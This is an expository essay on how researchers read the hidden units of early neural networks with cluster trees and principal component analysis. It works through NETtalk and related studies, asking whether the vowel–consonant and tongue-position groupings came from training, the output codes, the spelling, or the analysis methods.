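# Cluster and principal-component analysis of hidden units in neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s

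## How hidden layers were read with trees and principal components

An artificial neural network is a set of simple processing units joined by weighted connections. A learning procedure trains it by presenting examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs are right or nearly right. In the mid-1980s researchers learned to train networks with extra units between the input and the output. These networks worked, often surprisingly well, but nobody had specified what the extra units should do, and it was hard to work out their role from a list of the final weights.

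Researchers ran their trained networks on many inputs, recorded the activity of the hidden units, and analyzed the recordings with statistical methods that other fields had used for years. Hierarchical cluster analysis arranges the recordings in a tree, grouping similar ones into ever larger clusters. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the recordings vary most. The two best-known trees appear in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) and *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990). The first tree separates vowels from consonants in NETtalk, a network that converts spelling into speech sounds. The second separates nouns from verbs in a network trained to predict the next word of a sentence. To judge whether the networks discovered these categories, we also need to know how the methods affect the data and what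 groupings would have appeared without any learning.

### Hidden units

In a layered network, activity passes in one direction, from a layer of input units through one or more intermediate layers to a layer of output units. Each unit adds up the activities it receives, multiplying each by the weight on its connection, and passes the total through an S-shaped function. In NETtalk the rule for unit i was

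aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ, sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ))

where sⱼ is the activity of unit j in the layer below and wᵢⱼ is the weight from j to i. A total of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, a total of 3 gives about 0.95, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. Each unit also has an adjustable threshold, which works like one more weight from a unit that is always on.

Some tasks require hidden units, which lie between a network's inputs and outputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) observed in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network whose inputs connect directly to its outputs has no internal representation and tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs. This is a handicap when similar inputs need different outputs. One such task is deciding whether a row of on-off units is symmetrical about its centre, because the state of any single input unit is no evidence either way.

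Training examples give target values for a network's output units but not for its hidden units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described backpropagation, which addresses this problem, in its now familiar form. A forward pass computes the activity of every unit for a given input. The error is half the sum of squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. A backward pass then uses the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error. For an output unit j with activity sⱼ and target dⱼ, the error signal is δⱼ = (sⱼ − dⱼ) sⱼ(1 − sⱼ). For a hidden unit i it is δᵢ = sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) Σⱼ δⱼ wⱼᵢ, so the error signals of the units it feeds contribute in proportion to the connecting weights. Each weight wⱼᵢ then changes by −ε δⱼ sᵢ, where ε is a small step size, and the cycle repeats over the training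 examples. The starting weights are small random numbers because, if they were all equal, the hidden units in a layer would always receive equal corrections and remain identical.

In small networks, a person could often see what the hidden units did. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units on the symmetry task, and a drawing of the weights showed the solution. Inputs at mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other pattern could cancel. A second network learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. It represented 24 people with six hidden units. One unit mainly encoded nationality, another generation, and a third the branch of the family.

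Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, wrote that examining units and weights one by one becomes difficult or impossible in larger networks, with hundreds of hidden units and tens or hundreds of thousands of weights. The standard NETtalk network, with 80 hidden units, already had 18,629 weights.

Hidden units were hard to read partly because there were many of them, but also because a single unit often had no one clear meaning. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguished local from distributed representations. In a local representation each entity has its own unit, whereas in a distributed one each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. Backpropagation often produces distributed representations. In NETtalk, about a fifth of the hidden units were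 highly active for a typical input. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found one unit that responded only to vowels and a few others with a clear role, but most units took part in more than one regularity. When they trained further networks from different random weights, they could not match the units of one network to those of another.

The natural object of study is therefore the whole pattern of activity across the hidden units. Their activity levels for one input form a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a layer of 80 units, each vector is a point in an 80-dimensional space. The set of all possible activation vectors is the layer's state space. Researchers can then look for inputs whose vectors lie close together, instead of asking what each unit does.

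An invented example shows how the distances between activity vectors can reveal a grouping that no single unit does. Suppose three hidden units respond to three nouns with the vectors (0.1, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), and to three verbs with (0.5, 0.9, 0.9), (0.9, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.5). No single unit identifies the category, because each has an activity of 0.5 for two of the nouns and one of the verbs. But any two nouns are 0.57 apart, as are any two verbs, while every noun is at least 0.69 from every verb.

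Researchers can also use distances to compare networks. Renumbering the hidden units reorders the entries of every activation vector but doesn't change the distance between any two vectors. Two networks may therefore arrange their inputs in the same way even if no unit in one resembles a unit in the other.

### Building a tree

The idea of applying cluster analysis to hidden units seems to have come from the connectionist researcher Stephen Hanson. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, credits him with suggesting it to Sejnowski and Rosenberg, citing a 1989 article by Hanson and David Burr. In the NETtalk paper, Sejnowski and Rosenberg thank Hanson and Andrew Olson for their part in the statistical analysis. The technique was not new, and both the NETtalk paper and Rosenberg's follow-up refer the reader to a 1974 textbook by Everitt.

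A network may process thousands of inputs, and a cluster tree with thousands of leaves is hard to compute and even harder to print. Analysts therefore usually averaged hidden-unit activity over groups of inputs before clustering. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged over all occurrences of each pairing of a letter with a sound, which left 79 vectors. Elman averaged over all occurrences of each word, which reduced more than 27,000 vectors to 29.

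The analyst also has to choose a distance measure. The most common is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each unit. An alternative is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Rosenberg used 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two vectors, so the distance runs from 0 for vectors that rise and fall together to 2 for exact opposites.

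Euclidean distance and correlation distance (1 − r) can give a point different nearest neighbours. By Euclidean distance, the vector (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) is much closer to (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) than to (0.3, 0.6, 0.9), at 0.28 against 0.75. By 1 − r, it is at distance 0 from (0.3, 0.6, 0.9), which has the same profile at three times the strength, and as far as possible from (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Correlation ignores the overall level of activity, which is sensible if only the pattern matters to the later layers and misleading if the level matters too.

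With points and distances in hand, the procedure is short:

1. Put each of the n points in a group of its own.
2. Find the two groups that are closest together.
3. Merge them, and record the distance at which the merge happened.
4. Work out the distance from the new group to each of the others.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when one group is left.

Joining n points into a single cluster always takes n − 1 merges. The dendrogram records them as a tree whose leaves are the original points and whose forks are drawn at the distances where groups merged. Cutting across the tree at any height gives the groups that existed at that distance. The left-to-right order of the leaves is less informative than it looks, because the two branches at any fork can be swapped without changing the tree, so two adjacent leaves may have been joined only at the last merge.

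Step 4 needs a rule for the distance between groups, called the linkage, since a group is no longer a single point. Each of the three common linkages compares pairs made of one member from each group. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest pair, complete linkage uses the distance between the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs. Rosenberg called average linkage "centroid", a term that now usually means the distance between the two groups' mean points. The NETtalk paper used complete linkage. Rosenberg showed trees made with average linkage and reported similar results from complete linkage.

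Four points on a line, at 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.3, show how much the choice can matter. The gaps between neighbours are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the points are nearly evenly spaced, with no obvious place to divide them.

All three rules first merge the points 0 and 1.0. Single linkage measures distance to the nearest member of a group, so the point 2.1 is 1.1 from the new group and 1.2 from the point 3.3. It therefore joins the group, and the point 3.3 joins next, at a distance of 1.2. Complete linkage measures distance to the farthest member, here the point 0, so the point 2.1 is 2.1 from the group. It therefore merges with the point 3.3 instead, at a distance of 1.2. The two pairs then merge at a distance of 3.3, the distance between the outermost points.

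| Linkage | First merge | Second merge | Third merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0 and 1.0, at 1.0 | 2.1 joins them, at 1.1 | 3.3 joins them, at 1.2 |
| Complete | 0 and 1.0, at 1.0 | 2.1 and 3.3, at 1.2 | the two pairs, at 3.3 |
| Average | 0 and 1.0, at 1.0 | 2.1 and 3.3, at 1.2 | the two pairs, at 2.2 |

Single linkage has produced a chain, adding each point to the end of the last. Complete linkage has produced two pairs with a long stem between them, which a reader would take for two natural kinds. But the gap between the pairs, from 1.0 to 2.1, is smaller than the gap inside the second pair, from 2.1 to 3.3. The division is also unstable. If the third point moves from 2.1 to 1.9, complete linkage groups the first three points and leaves 3.3 on its own.

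The algorithm produces a tree for any data, even when the points form no groups. The height of the forks offers some guidance, since well-separated groups merge at much greater distances than the points within them. But complete linkage exaggerates this contrast, so it is better to look at the original distances between points as well.

In spaces of many dimensions, clustering can produce a sensible tree even when the points are all about equally far apart. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria clustered 65 averaged vectors from a reading network with 300 hidden units and obtained a largely sensible tree. But the distances between the points had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.6, so he judged that clustering them did not make much sense.

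### Finding the main directions

A tree keeps only the order in which points merge, while PCA keeps their positions and changes the axes. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, explained that changing the axes is useful because the dimensions of interest in a distributed representation need not line up with individual hidden units and will usually cut across them. PCA rotates the axes so that the first lies along the direction of greatest variation, the second along the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

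The calculation starts from the covariance matrix. For n activation vectors, let Pᵢₐ be the activity of hidden unit i for input a, and let mᵢ be that unit's mean over all inputs. The entry for units i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = Σₐ (Pᵢₐ − mᵢ)(Pⱼₐ − mⱼ)

The diagonal entries measure how much each unit varies. The off-diagonal entries are positive where two units tend to rise together and negative where one tends to rise as the other falls. (Many textbooks divide by n or n − 1, which rescales every entry but doesn't affect what follows.) The principal directions are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors v that multiplication by S only rescales, so that Sv = λv. The eigenvalue λ equals the variance along that direction. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so the rotation preserves the total variance, and each component's share is its eigenvalue divided by that total.

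Take a hidden layer of two units with the covariance matrix

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Unit 2 | 4 | 5 |

The eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)² − 16 = 0, which gives λ = 9 and λ = 1. The eigenvector for λ = 9 is proportional to (1, 1), since the matrix turns (1, 1) into (9, 9). The eigenvector for λ = 1 is proportional to (1, −1). The total variance is 10. Each unit accounts for half of it, but the first principal component, along which both units rise and fall together, accounts for 90%. An analyst could plot each activation vector as a single number on that axis and lose only a tenth of the variation.

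PCA loses no information if the analyst keeps all the components, because a rotation preserves the distances between points. When the analyst keeps only two or three of 70 or 300 components to draw a plot, points that are far apart in state space can appear at the same spot.

A component with high variance may also matter little to the network. Suppose the two units above feed an output unit through weights of 1 and −1. The output then depends on the difference between their activities, which is the second component, so the component with 90% of the variance has no effect on it. The eigenvalues do not reflect this because they are calculated from the hidden activity alone. Elman also noted that PCA is linear, while later layers may combine the components nonlinearly, so the analysis may be incomplete.

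PCA is especially useful when the order of events matters. A dendrogram groups similar activation vectors but doesn't show the order in which they occurred. An analyst can plot the vectors on two principal axes and connect them in sequence to trace how a network's state changes, for example from the first word of a sentence to the last. In his 1990 paper, Elman noted that clustering loses the temporal relationship between states and named PCA as a promising remedy.

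### The simple recurrent network

A network's hidden activity can trace a path only if the network has some memory of what came before. A layered network has none, so it gives the same hidden activity for the same input every time. NETtalk dealt with context by taking in seven letters at once. Elman objected that this sort of solution fixes the maximum length of a pattern in advance and makes the same pattern look quite different when it is shifted by one position.

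His alternative, the simple recurrent network (SRN), modified a design by Michael Jordan in which the output fed back into the network. In an SRN it is the hidden layer that feeds back. Alongside the input units stands a set of context units, one for each hidden unit. After every step the network copies each hidden unit's activity to its context unit, over a connection with a fixed weight of 1.0. At the next step the context units and the new input together activate the hidden units. In symbols,

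h(t) = g(W x(t) + U h(t − 1) + b)

where x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the vector of hidden activities, g is the S-shaped function applied to each unit, b holds the thresholds, and W and U are the weights from the input and context units. The output units then take their activity from h(t) in the ordinary way. Elman set the context units to 0.5 before the first step.

Training adjusts W, U and the output weights by backpropagation and leaves the copying connections fixed. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland pointed out that the procedure is completely local in time. At each step it treats the context as another input and does not trace the error back through the earlier steps that produced it. The usual task was to predict the next word or symbol from the current one by activating the output unit for it. The next item in the sequence supplies the right answer, so no one has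 to label the data.

The vector h(t) depends on x(t) and h(t − 1), which depends in turn on x(t − 1) and h(t − 2), and so on back to the start. The same word therefore produces a different activation vector in each context. An analyst can cluster the vectors for individual occurrences of words (tokens), or average the vectors for each word (type) and cluster the averages.

### Where the structure could come from

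If a tree or plot shows clear groups that make sense to a linguist, the structure could have come from one or more of four sources.

Most readers assume that training produced the clusters. In this account, backpropagation adjusted the network's random starting weights to reduce the error, and inputs that needed similar treatment ended up with similar activation vectors. An analyst can test this directly with an untrained control, by running the same inputs through a network with random weights and applying the same analysis.

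The structure found in hidden units may already be present in the data or their coding. A one-hot code gives each item a single active unit of its own, so any two items are the same distance apart, √2, and the code contributes no grouping. If two speech sounds instead share most of the features in their codes, they are close together before the network has done anything. Even with one-hot codes, the order of the items can be informative, because nouns and verbs occur in different contexts. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, reconsidered the implications of Elman-style cluster analyses in light of work by Finch and Chater on linguistically meaningful categories. The useful comparison here is a tree built without a network, from the codes or from counts of which items occur next to which.

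A network's architecture can also group its states without any learning. For example, suppose an SRN has one hidden unit with hand-picked weights, h(t) = g(2x(t) + h(t − 1) − 1), and starts from 0.5. Its final activity is 0.86 after the input 11, 0.80 after 01, 0.45 after 10 and 0.35 after 00. Any of the three linkage rules sorts these values into two pairs by their last digit, then splits each pair by the first digit. This happens because the slope of g is never more than a quarter, so each step shrinks the differences left by earlier inputs to a quarter or less, while the newest input moves the state by a larger amount. Kolen argued that recurrent networks in general are prone to this. Structure that comes from a network's design and small initial weights, before any training, is called architectural bias.

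The analysis itself can also produce misleading structure. Four points on a line, for example, can form two pairs under one linkage rule and a chain under another. Elman passed on Tony Plate's warning that averaging each word's hidden vectors in a recurrent network can create misleading similarities too. Hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding inputs, and words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their averages can be similar even in a network that has learned nothing. Elman recommended also clustering the individual tokens and checking that each is closer to other tokens of its own type than to tokens of any other type.

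## NETtalk: vowels, consonants and what the codes supplied

NETtalk is a good first case because Sejnowski and Rosenberg published the code for every speech sound it learned, and Rosenberg trained another version with a different code. NETtalk produced a string of phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language, which a commercial synthesizer called DECtalk could play aloud. DECtalk's own software converted text to phonemes using hand-written rules and a stored list of common and irregular pronunciations. NETtalk started with neither and learned the conversion from examples.

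### The network and its task

The network read text through a seven-letter window and output the sound of the middle letter, using the other letters as context. Each position had 29 input units, 26 for letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. The input code was one-hot, so it did not represent "a" as more similar to "e" than to "t". The 203 input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The published total of 18,629 weights includes the 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 connections and a threshold for each of the 309 units.

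Five of the 26 output units dealt with stress and syllable boundaries. The other 21 mostly stood for articulatory features, which describe how a speaker makes a sound: where in the mouth it is formed, whether the vocal cords vibrate, and how high the tongue is. The target pattern for /p/, as in "pet", had two feature units on, "labial" (made at the lips) and "stop" (the airflow is blocked). The pattern for /b/, as in "bet", also had "voiced" on.

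Each letter needed exactly one target, but English words often have more letters than sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore aligned every word with its transcription and inserted a silent symbol where a letter had no sound. "Phone" became /f-on-/, in which the "p" stands for /f/ and the "h" and final "e" are silent. Where one letter stood for two sounds, as the "o" of "one" stands for a /w/ and a vowel, they made up a compound phoneme.

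The network they analyzed had learned the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary and gave the right phoneme for 95% of the letters. A larger version with 120 hidden units reached 98%. Without further training, it got 77% of the phonemes right in the full dictionary of 20,012 words, so it had learned general regularities as well as particular words.

A version without hidden units, with inputs connected directly to outputs, still reached 82%. Much of the task therefore consists of simple correspondences between letters and sounds. Telling vowels from consonants is presumably part of this easy portion, since in English the middle letter nearly always determines which one the sound is. The network also learned this distinction early. When trained on a transcript of a child's speech, it at first produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which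 sounded like babbling.

### The tree of letter-to-sound pairs

Sejnowski and Rosenberg built their tree from the 79 averaged vectors, one for each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced /k/ or "c" pronounced /s/. They used Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

They described the analysis as a test of whether letter-to-sound correspondences were the main organizing variable in the hidden layer, but it can't quite test that, because averaging over each correspondence removes all the variation within it. The tree can show how the correspondences are arranged, but not whether they are the natural units. Testing that would require clustering the individual windows, as Elman recommended doing with word tokens.

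The top fork of the tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Within the vowels, the next most important variable was the letter, so the various sounds of "a" tended to fall together. The consonants followed what the 1987 paper called a mixed strategy, based more on similarity of sound. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988) described the same tree in *Learning and Representation in Connectionist Models*, they dropped the qualification and wrote that the consonants clustered by sound.

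Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchies, with some differences in detail. They concluded that the invariant properties of a network lie in groups of units rather than in single units or connections, and suggested that the same might be true of the brain. The example soon appeared in philosophy, where Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) used it in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* to contrast brain-like processing with logical inference over symbols.

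The agreement between the three trees rules out the possibility that the fork was an accident of the starting weights. The fork could still have come from the training words, the input and output codes, or the way the analysts averaged and clustered the activity. These were the same for all three networks, so structure from any of them would appear in all three trees.

### How much the output code could explain

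An obvious suspect is the output code. If the target patterns for vowels already resemble one another, a network that learns to produce them may group the vowels for that reason alone. The appendix to the 1987 paper lists the features of every phoneme, so anyone can check by counting the output units on which two targets differ. Here are the counts for two vowels and two consonants:

| | /i/ (Pete) | /I/ (bit) | /p/ (pet) | /b/ (bet) |
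|---|---|---|---|---|
| /i/ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| /I/ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| /p/ | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| /b/ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The Euclidean distance between two on-off codes is the square root of the number of positions where they differ. Complete linkage would join /i/ to /I/ and /p/ to /b/ at a distance of 1, then join the two pairs at 2. The target codes alone are therefore enough to separate these vowels from these consonants.

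The codes in the appendix separate vowels from consonants throughout. Three units stand for vowel height (high, medium and low), and every vowel has at least one of them on. Six others stand for consonant type (stop, nasal, fricative, affricate, glide and liquid), and every consonant has at least one of those on. Only the compound sound in "one", a consonant plus a vowel, has units from both sets on.

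Verschure (1992), in *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, based a critique on this fact. He counted how often each feature occurred in the codes for vowels and for consonants, and found that only 8 of 24 features occurred in both, usually with a single exception on one side. He concluded that the vowel–consonant distinction was "put in by the designers of the system". He argued that the reasoning was circular because the designers described the task in phonetic features, translated the features into patterns of activity, trained a network to separate the patterns, and then interpreted the separation in phonetic terms.

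Verschure extended the argument in a longer chapter, *Connectionist explanation*. He argued that networks with different starting weights end up with the same clusters because the same target patterns force them to.

Verschure's count makes the vowel and consonant codes look more distinct than they were. According to the appendix, each of the six units for position in the mouth has two names, such as "labial" and "front 1" or "dental" and "front 2", and he counted the names separately. He also counted "unvoiced" as a feature, although it only means that the "voiced" unit is off. His 24 features therefore correspond to 17 units, and vowels and consonants share all six position units. However, the one symbol he found on the wrong side of the vowel-consonant divide was probably not an exception. He took it for the "c" of "logic", but it has a vowel's code, and a later replication lists it among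 the vowels.

The shared position units affect the distances between codes. Among ten simple vowels and the six stops /p/, /b/, /t/, /d/, /k/ and /g/, two stops differ on average in 2.2 output units, two vowels in 3.9, and a vowel and a stop in 4.5. The vowels' codes are therefore only a little closer to each other than to those of the stops. Some vowels are closer to a stop than to some other vowels. For example, /I/ differs from /p/ in two units but from /u/, the vowel of "lute", in three. Complete linkage on these 16 codes soon produces ties, and one way of breaking them joins the vowels of "bought" and "book" to /k/ and /g/ before any other vowel.

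I take this to mean that Verschure was right that the codes contributed to the result but went too far in saying that they completely determined it. The codes gave the network nine output units that follow the division between vowels and consonants, and the hidden layer had to carry enough information to drive them. But the codes alone don't produce a clean tree. The better test is to remove those features and check whether the tree still separates vowels from consonants.

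### One output unit for each phoneme

Rosenberg had already done so in 1987, five years before Verschure's critique, which doesn't discuss the result. At the suggestion of the computer scientist Jerome Feldman, he gave each of the 55 phonemes its own output unit. With this one-hot code, the targets no longer contained information about how phonemes might be grouped. He kept the same inputs and 80 hidden units.

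He trained this network on a much larger set of words. The paper gives the number as 11,000 in one place and 16,000 in others, but only the larger figure fits its total of 160,000 words over ten passes. The network got 92% of phonemes and 56% of whole words right on the training set, and 90% and 49% on 1,000 new words.

Rosenberg recorded the hidden units' activity on these new words, with learning switched off. For each of 48 phonemes, he averaged the activity over all the windows with that pronunciation, regardless of the middle letter. He left out the windows that the network got wrong, and reported that including them made no significant difference. He then clustered the 48 averages using correlation distance and average linkage.

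Without the articulatory code, the vowels and consonants still formed the two main branches. The vowel branch contained only vowels. On the consonant side Rosenberg noted two exceptions, /y/ and the compound sound in "one", both borderline cases. The code was therefore not necessary for this division, though it may well have helped produce it in the original network.

Much of the division between vowels and consonants that the network learned was already available in the spelling. The letters "a", "e", "i", "o", "u" and "y" account for at least 99.9% of the spellings of each of the ten vowels that Rosenberg tabulated, and apart from "y" they seldom stand for consonants. In the input code, all letters are equally different from one another, but the task links the vowel letters. For example, the weak vowel at the start of "about" corresponds to all five main vowel letters in substantial proportions,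 so a network that learns to pronounce it has to produce the same output for windows centred on five different letters.

Aligning letters with sounds sharpens the pattern further. Someone has to decide which letter in a word carries which sound. In their replication of NETtalk, *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*, Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz (1989) aligned consonants with consonants and vowels with vowels. If the NETtalk team did anything similar, a human judgement about vowels and consonants went into the training data, even when the codes contained no phonetic features.

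### Tongue position, or spelling?

The lower branches of Rosenberg's tree seemed more interesting, because they grouped vowels by tongue position even though neither the network's inputs nor its outputs contained information about tongues. Phoneticians classify vowels by whether the tongue is toward the front or back of the mouth ("place") and whether it is high or low ("height"). The vowel branch divided first into front vowels, such as those of "Pete", "bit" and "bet", and back vowels, such as those of "lute", "book" and "father". The central vowels then split off from the back group, and further down, the high vowels separated from the low ones.

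Rosenberg examined this more closely with factor analysis, a relative of PCA. He treated each of ten simple vowels as a variable with 80 measurements, one for each hidden unit, and calculated the 10 × 10 table of correlations between them. The procedure first extracts principal components, then rotates the ones it keeps so that each variable correlates strongly with as few of them as possible. The correlations between the vowels and the rotated factors are called loadings.

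Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance, in almost equal shares. The vowels of "bought", "father" and "bat" loaded most heavily on the first, which he interpreted as lowness. Those of "lute" and "book" loaded most heavily on the second, which he called backness, and those of "Pete" and "bit" on the third, which he called frontness. The weak vowel of "about" also loaded strongly on the third factor, and he described this as a bit of an anomaly.

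He then used linear regression to predict the textbook values of place and height for each vowel from its three loadings:

value = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + b₃f₃

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the loadings and the regression chooses the b's to fit as closely as possible. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.96 for place and 0.96 for height.

These high figures rest on only ten points, and a regression with several adjustable coefficients will fit ten points fairly well even if the predictors are irrelevant. For n points and k unrelated predictors, the expected value of R², the proportion of variance explained, is k/(n − 1). With ten vowels, this is 0.33 for three predictors, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.58, and 0.44 for four, equivalent to about 0.67. The fits for the hidden units are well above these levels and remain impressive.

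Rosenberg next tested whether the network's mistakes fit this pattern. If the hidden layer placed vowels by tongue position, the network should tend to confuse neighbouring vowels. He counted how often the network answered with each phoneme for each correct one, and ran the same kinds of analysis on the table of counts. As expected, the network tended to mistake vowels for vowels and consonants for consonants, and the vowels again fell into groups that he could label front, back and not high. But the network made too few errors to give him much to analyze, and the fits of 0.87 for place and 0.85 for height were not statistically significant (his F ratios correspond to p-values of about 0.08 and 0.11).

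Then Rosenberg did what many later analysts neglected to do, and looked for the same structure in the data without a network. He went through the 20,000-word dictionary and worked out how often each of the ten vowels is spelled with each letter. Rounded to whole percentages, the results were:

| Vowel | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /i/ (Pete) | 0 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
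| /I/ (bit) | 2 | 18 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| /E/ (bet) | 6 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| /@/ (bat) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| /a/ (father) | 33 | 1 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| /c/ (bought) | 42 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| /u/ (lute) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 46 | 51 | 0 |
| /U/ (book) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| /^/ (but) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 94 | 0 |
| /x/ (about) | 25 | 15 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 1 |

Vowels made with the tongue in similar positions tend to share letters. The vowels in "lute" and "book" have almost the same profile, as do those in "father" and "bought". A factor analysis of this table gave four factors, and a regression on their loadings predicted place with a correlation of 0.95 and height with 0.79. Rosenberg was surprised, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had described the regularity before. He pointed out that it also helps people guess a word's spelling by sounding it out.

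The table also suggests that we could just as well name the three factors from the hidden units after letters. The vowels that define "lowness" are the three most often spelled with "a". Those with the largest loadings on "backness" (/u/, /U/ and, more weakly, /^/) are the three most often spelled with "u". Those with the largest loadings on "frontness" are the four most often spelled with "e" or "i", including the anomalous vowel of "about".

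The six fits are easier to compare after adjusting for the number of predictors. The R² values in the table below come from the published F ratios. The last column rescales them so that the average chance result is 0 and a perfect fit is 1.

| Source of the factors | Predicted | Factors | Correlation | R² | Chance R² | Rescaled R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | Place | 3 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
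| Hidden units | Height | 3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Errors | Place | 4 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Errors | Height | 4 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Spelling | Place | 4 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Spelling | Height | 4 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

Spelling predicts place nearly as well as the hidden units do, which leaves little for the network to have learned. (The paper gives p < 0.001 for the spelling result, but the F ratio corresponds to about 0.0075, which is still significant.) The hidden units predict height well, but spelling predicts it only slightly better than chance, and not significantly.

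Rosenberg suggested that height may depend on several letters at once, which a count of single letters would miss and a seven-letter window could pick up. He proposed checking this with a network that sees only one letter at a time, which should have trouble with height if he was right. That would test whether the hidden layer had combined information across letters. For now, height is the best candidate for structure that training added to the single-letter statistics, though with ten vowels I wouldn't put much weight on the difference.

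### Why the lower branches disagree

In the 1987 tree of letter-to-sound pairs, vowels grouped by letter and consonants more by sound. In Rosenberg's tree of phonemes, vowels seemed to group by articulation and consonants by letter. One consonant group consisted of the sounds that "t" can stand for, including those at the start of "thin", "this" and "chin". Another put /f/ with /p/, presumably because of words like "phone". Other groups corresponded to the letters "g", "m", "n", "s" and "x".

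The two studies differed in nearly every choice an analyst or designer could make:

| | Sejnowski and Rosenberg | Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Output code | Articulatory features | One unit per phoneme |
| Training words | 1,000 common words | About 16,000 words |
| Words analyzed | The training words | 1,000 new words |
| Activity averaged over | 79 letter-to-sound pairs | 48 phonemes, correct answers only |
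| Distance | Euclidean | 1 − r |
| Linkage | Complete | Average |

Two of these choices seem to have had little effect. Rosenberg got similar trees with complete linkage, and including the wrong answers didn't change his results much. The other choices changed together, so we can't tell from these two studies which of them mattered.

I suspect the output code explains how the consonants grouped. With articulatory features, /p/ and /b/ have nearly the same target, so training pushes the network to treat them alike. With one unit per phoneme, that pressure disappears, and the strongest remaining connection between two consonants is a letter they share.

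For the vowels, the reversal may be partly an illusion. The 1987 averages kept the letter fixed, which directly favored grouping vowels spelled with the same letter. Rosenberg averaged across letters and found that the vowels grouped by place of articulation. But his dictionary count showed that vowels with a similar place of articulation have similar spellings. Both trees could therefore reflect the letters, the 1987 tree directly and Rosenberg's indirectly.

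Varying one choice at a time on a single network would settle this most clearly. *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) did part of this by applying several methods to one later model.

### Retraining on a second language

Tenorio and colleagues, at Purdue University, rebuilt NETtalk to compare it with the way children learn to speak. They kept the seven-letter window and the 80 hidden units, and expanded the articulatory output code to 32 units to cover the sounds of Spanish. Because they kept the articulatory features, their study can't test the effect of the output code, but it does examine how the tree develops during training and how a change of language affects it.

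Researchers later trained one network on about 1,000 words of first-grade children's speech and another on 918 words of Spanish from parents talking to a child. They averaged hidden activity over letter-to-sound pairs and used complete linkage, as in the original NETtalk study. After training, both networks grouped the vowel letters in a large cluster separate from the consonants. The Spanish clusters were more distinct. Spanish spelling is much more regular, and the researchers had transcribed the Spanish by rule, whereas the English transcriptions included the children's own errors and shortcuts. The Spanish consonants also formed groups based on sound, such as nasals and voiced velars, which fits the guess that articulatory outputs encourage such groups.

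The separation of vowels from consonants developed during training. After two passes through the Spanish text, "a", "e", "i" and "o" were together, but "u" and "y" were among the consonants. After four passes, "i" was among the consonants too. By the sixth, all the vowel letters were in one cluster with the markers for word and sentence boundaries, and by the tenth they had a cluster to themselves. These changes may not reflect learning alone, because the earlier and later trees have different leaves. The team seems to have labelled each window with the sound the network actually produced, which was often wrong early in training, and the number of distinct letter-to-sound pairs fell from 109 to 53 over the Spanish training.

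Next, Tenorio and colleagues took the network that had learned Spanish and trained it on the children's English. The number of pairs rose from 53 to 105, about the same as in the network trained only on English, but the pairs and the tree's hierarchy were different. Some of the correspondences for "u" and "i" now clustered with "m", "n", "t" and "d" instead of with the vowels. When a network learned English first and then Spanish, the vowel cluster eventually recovered, but some English correspondences survived, among them "v" pronounced as in English.

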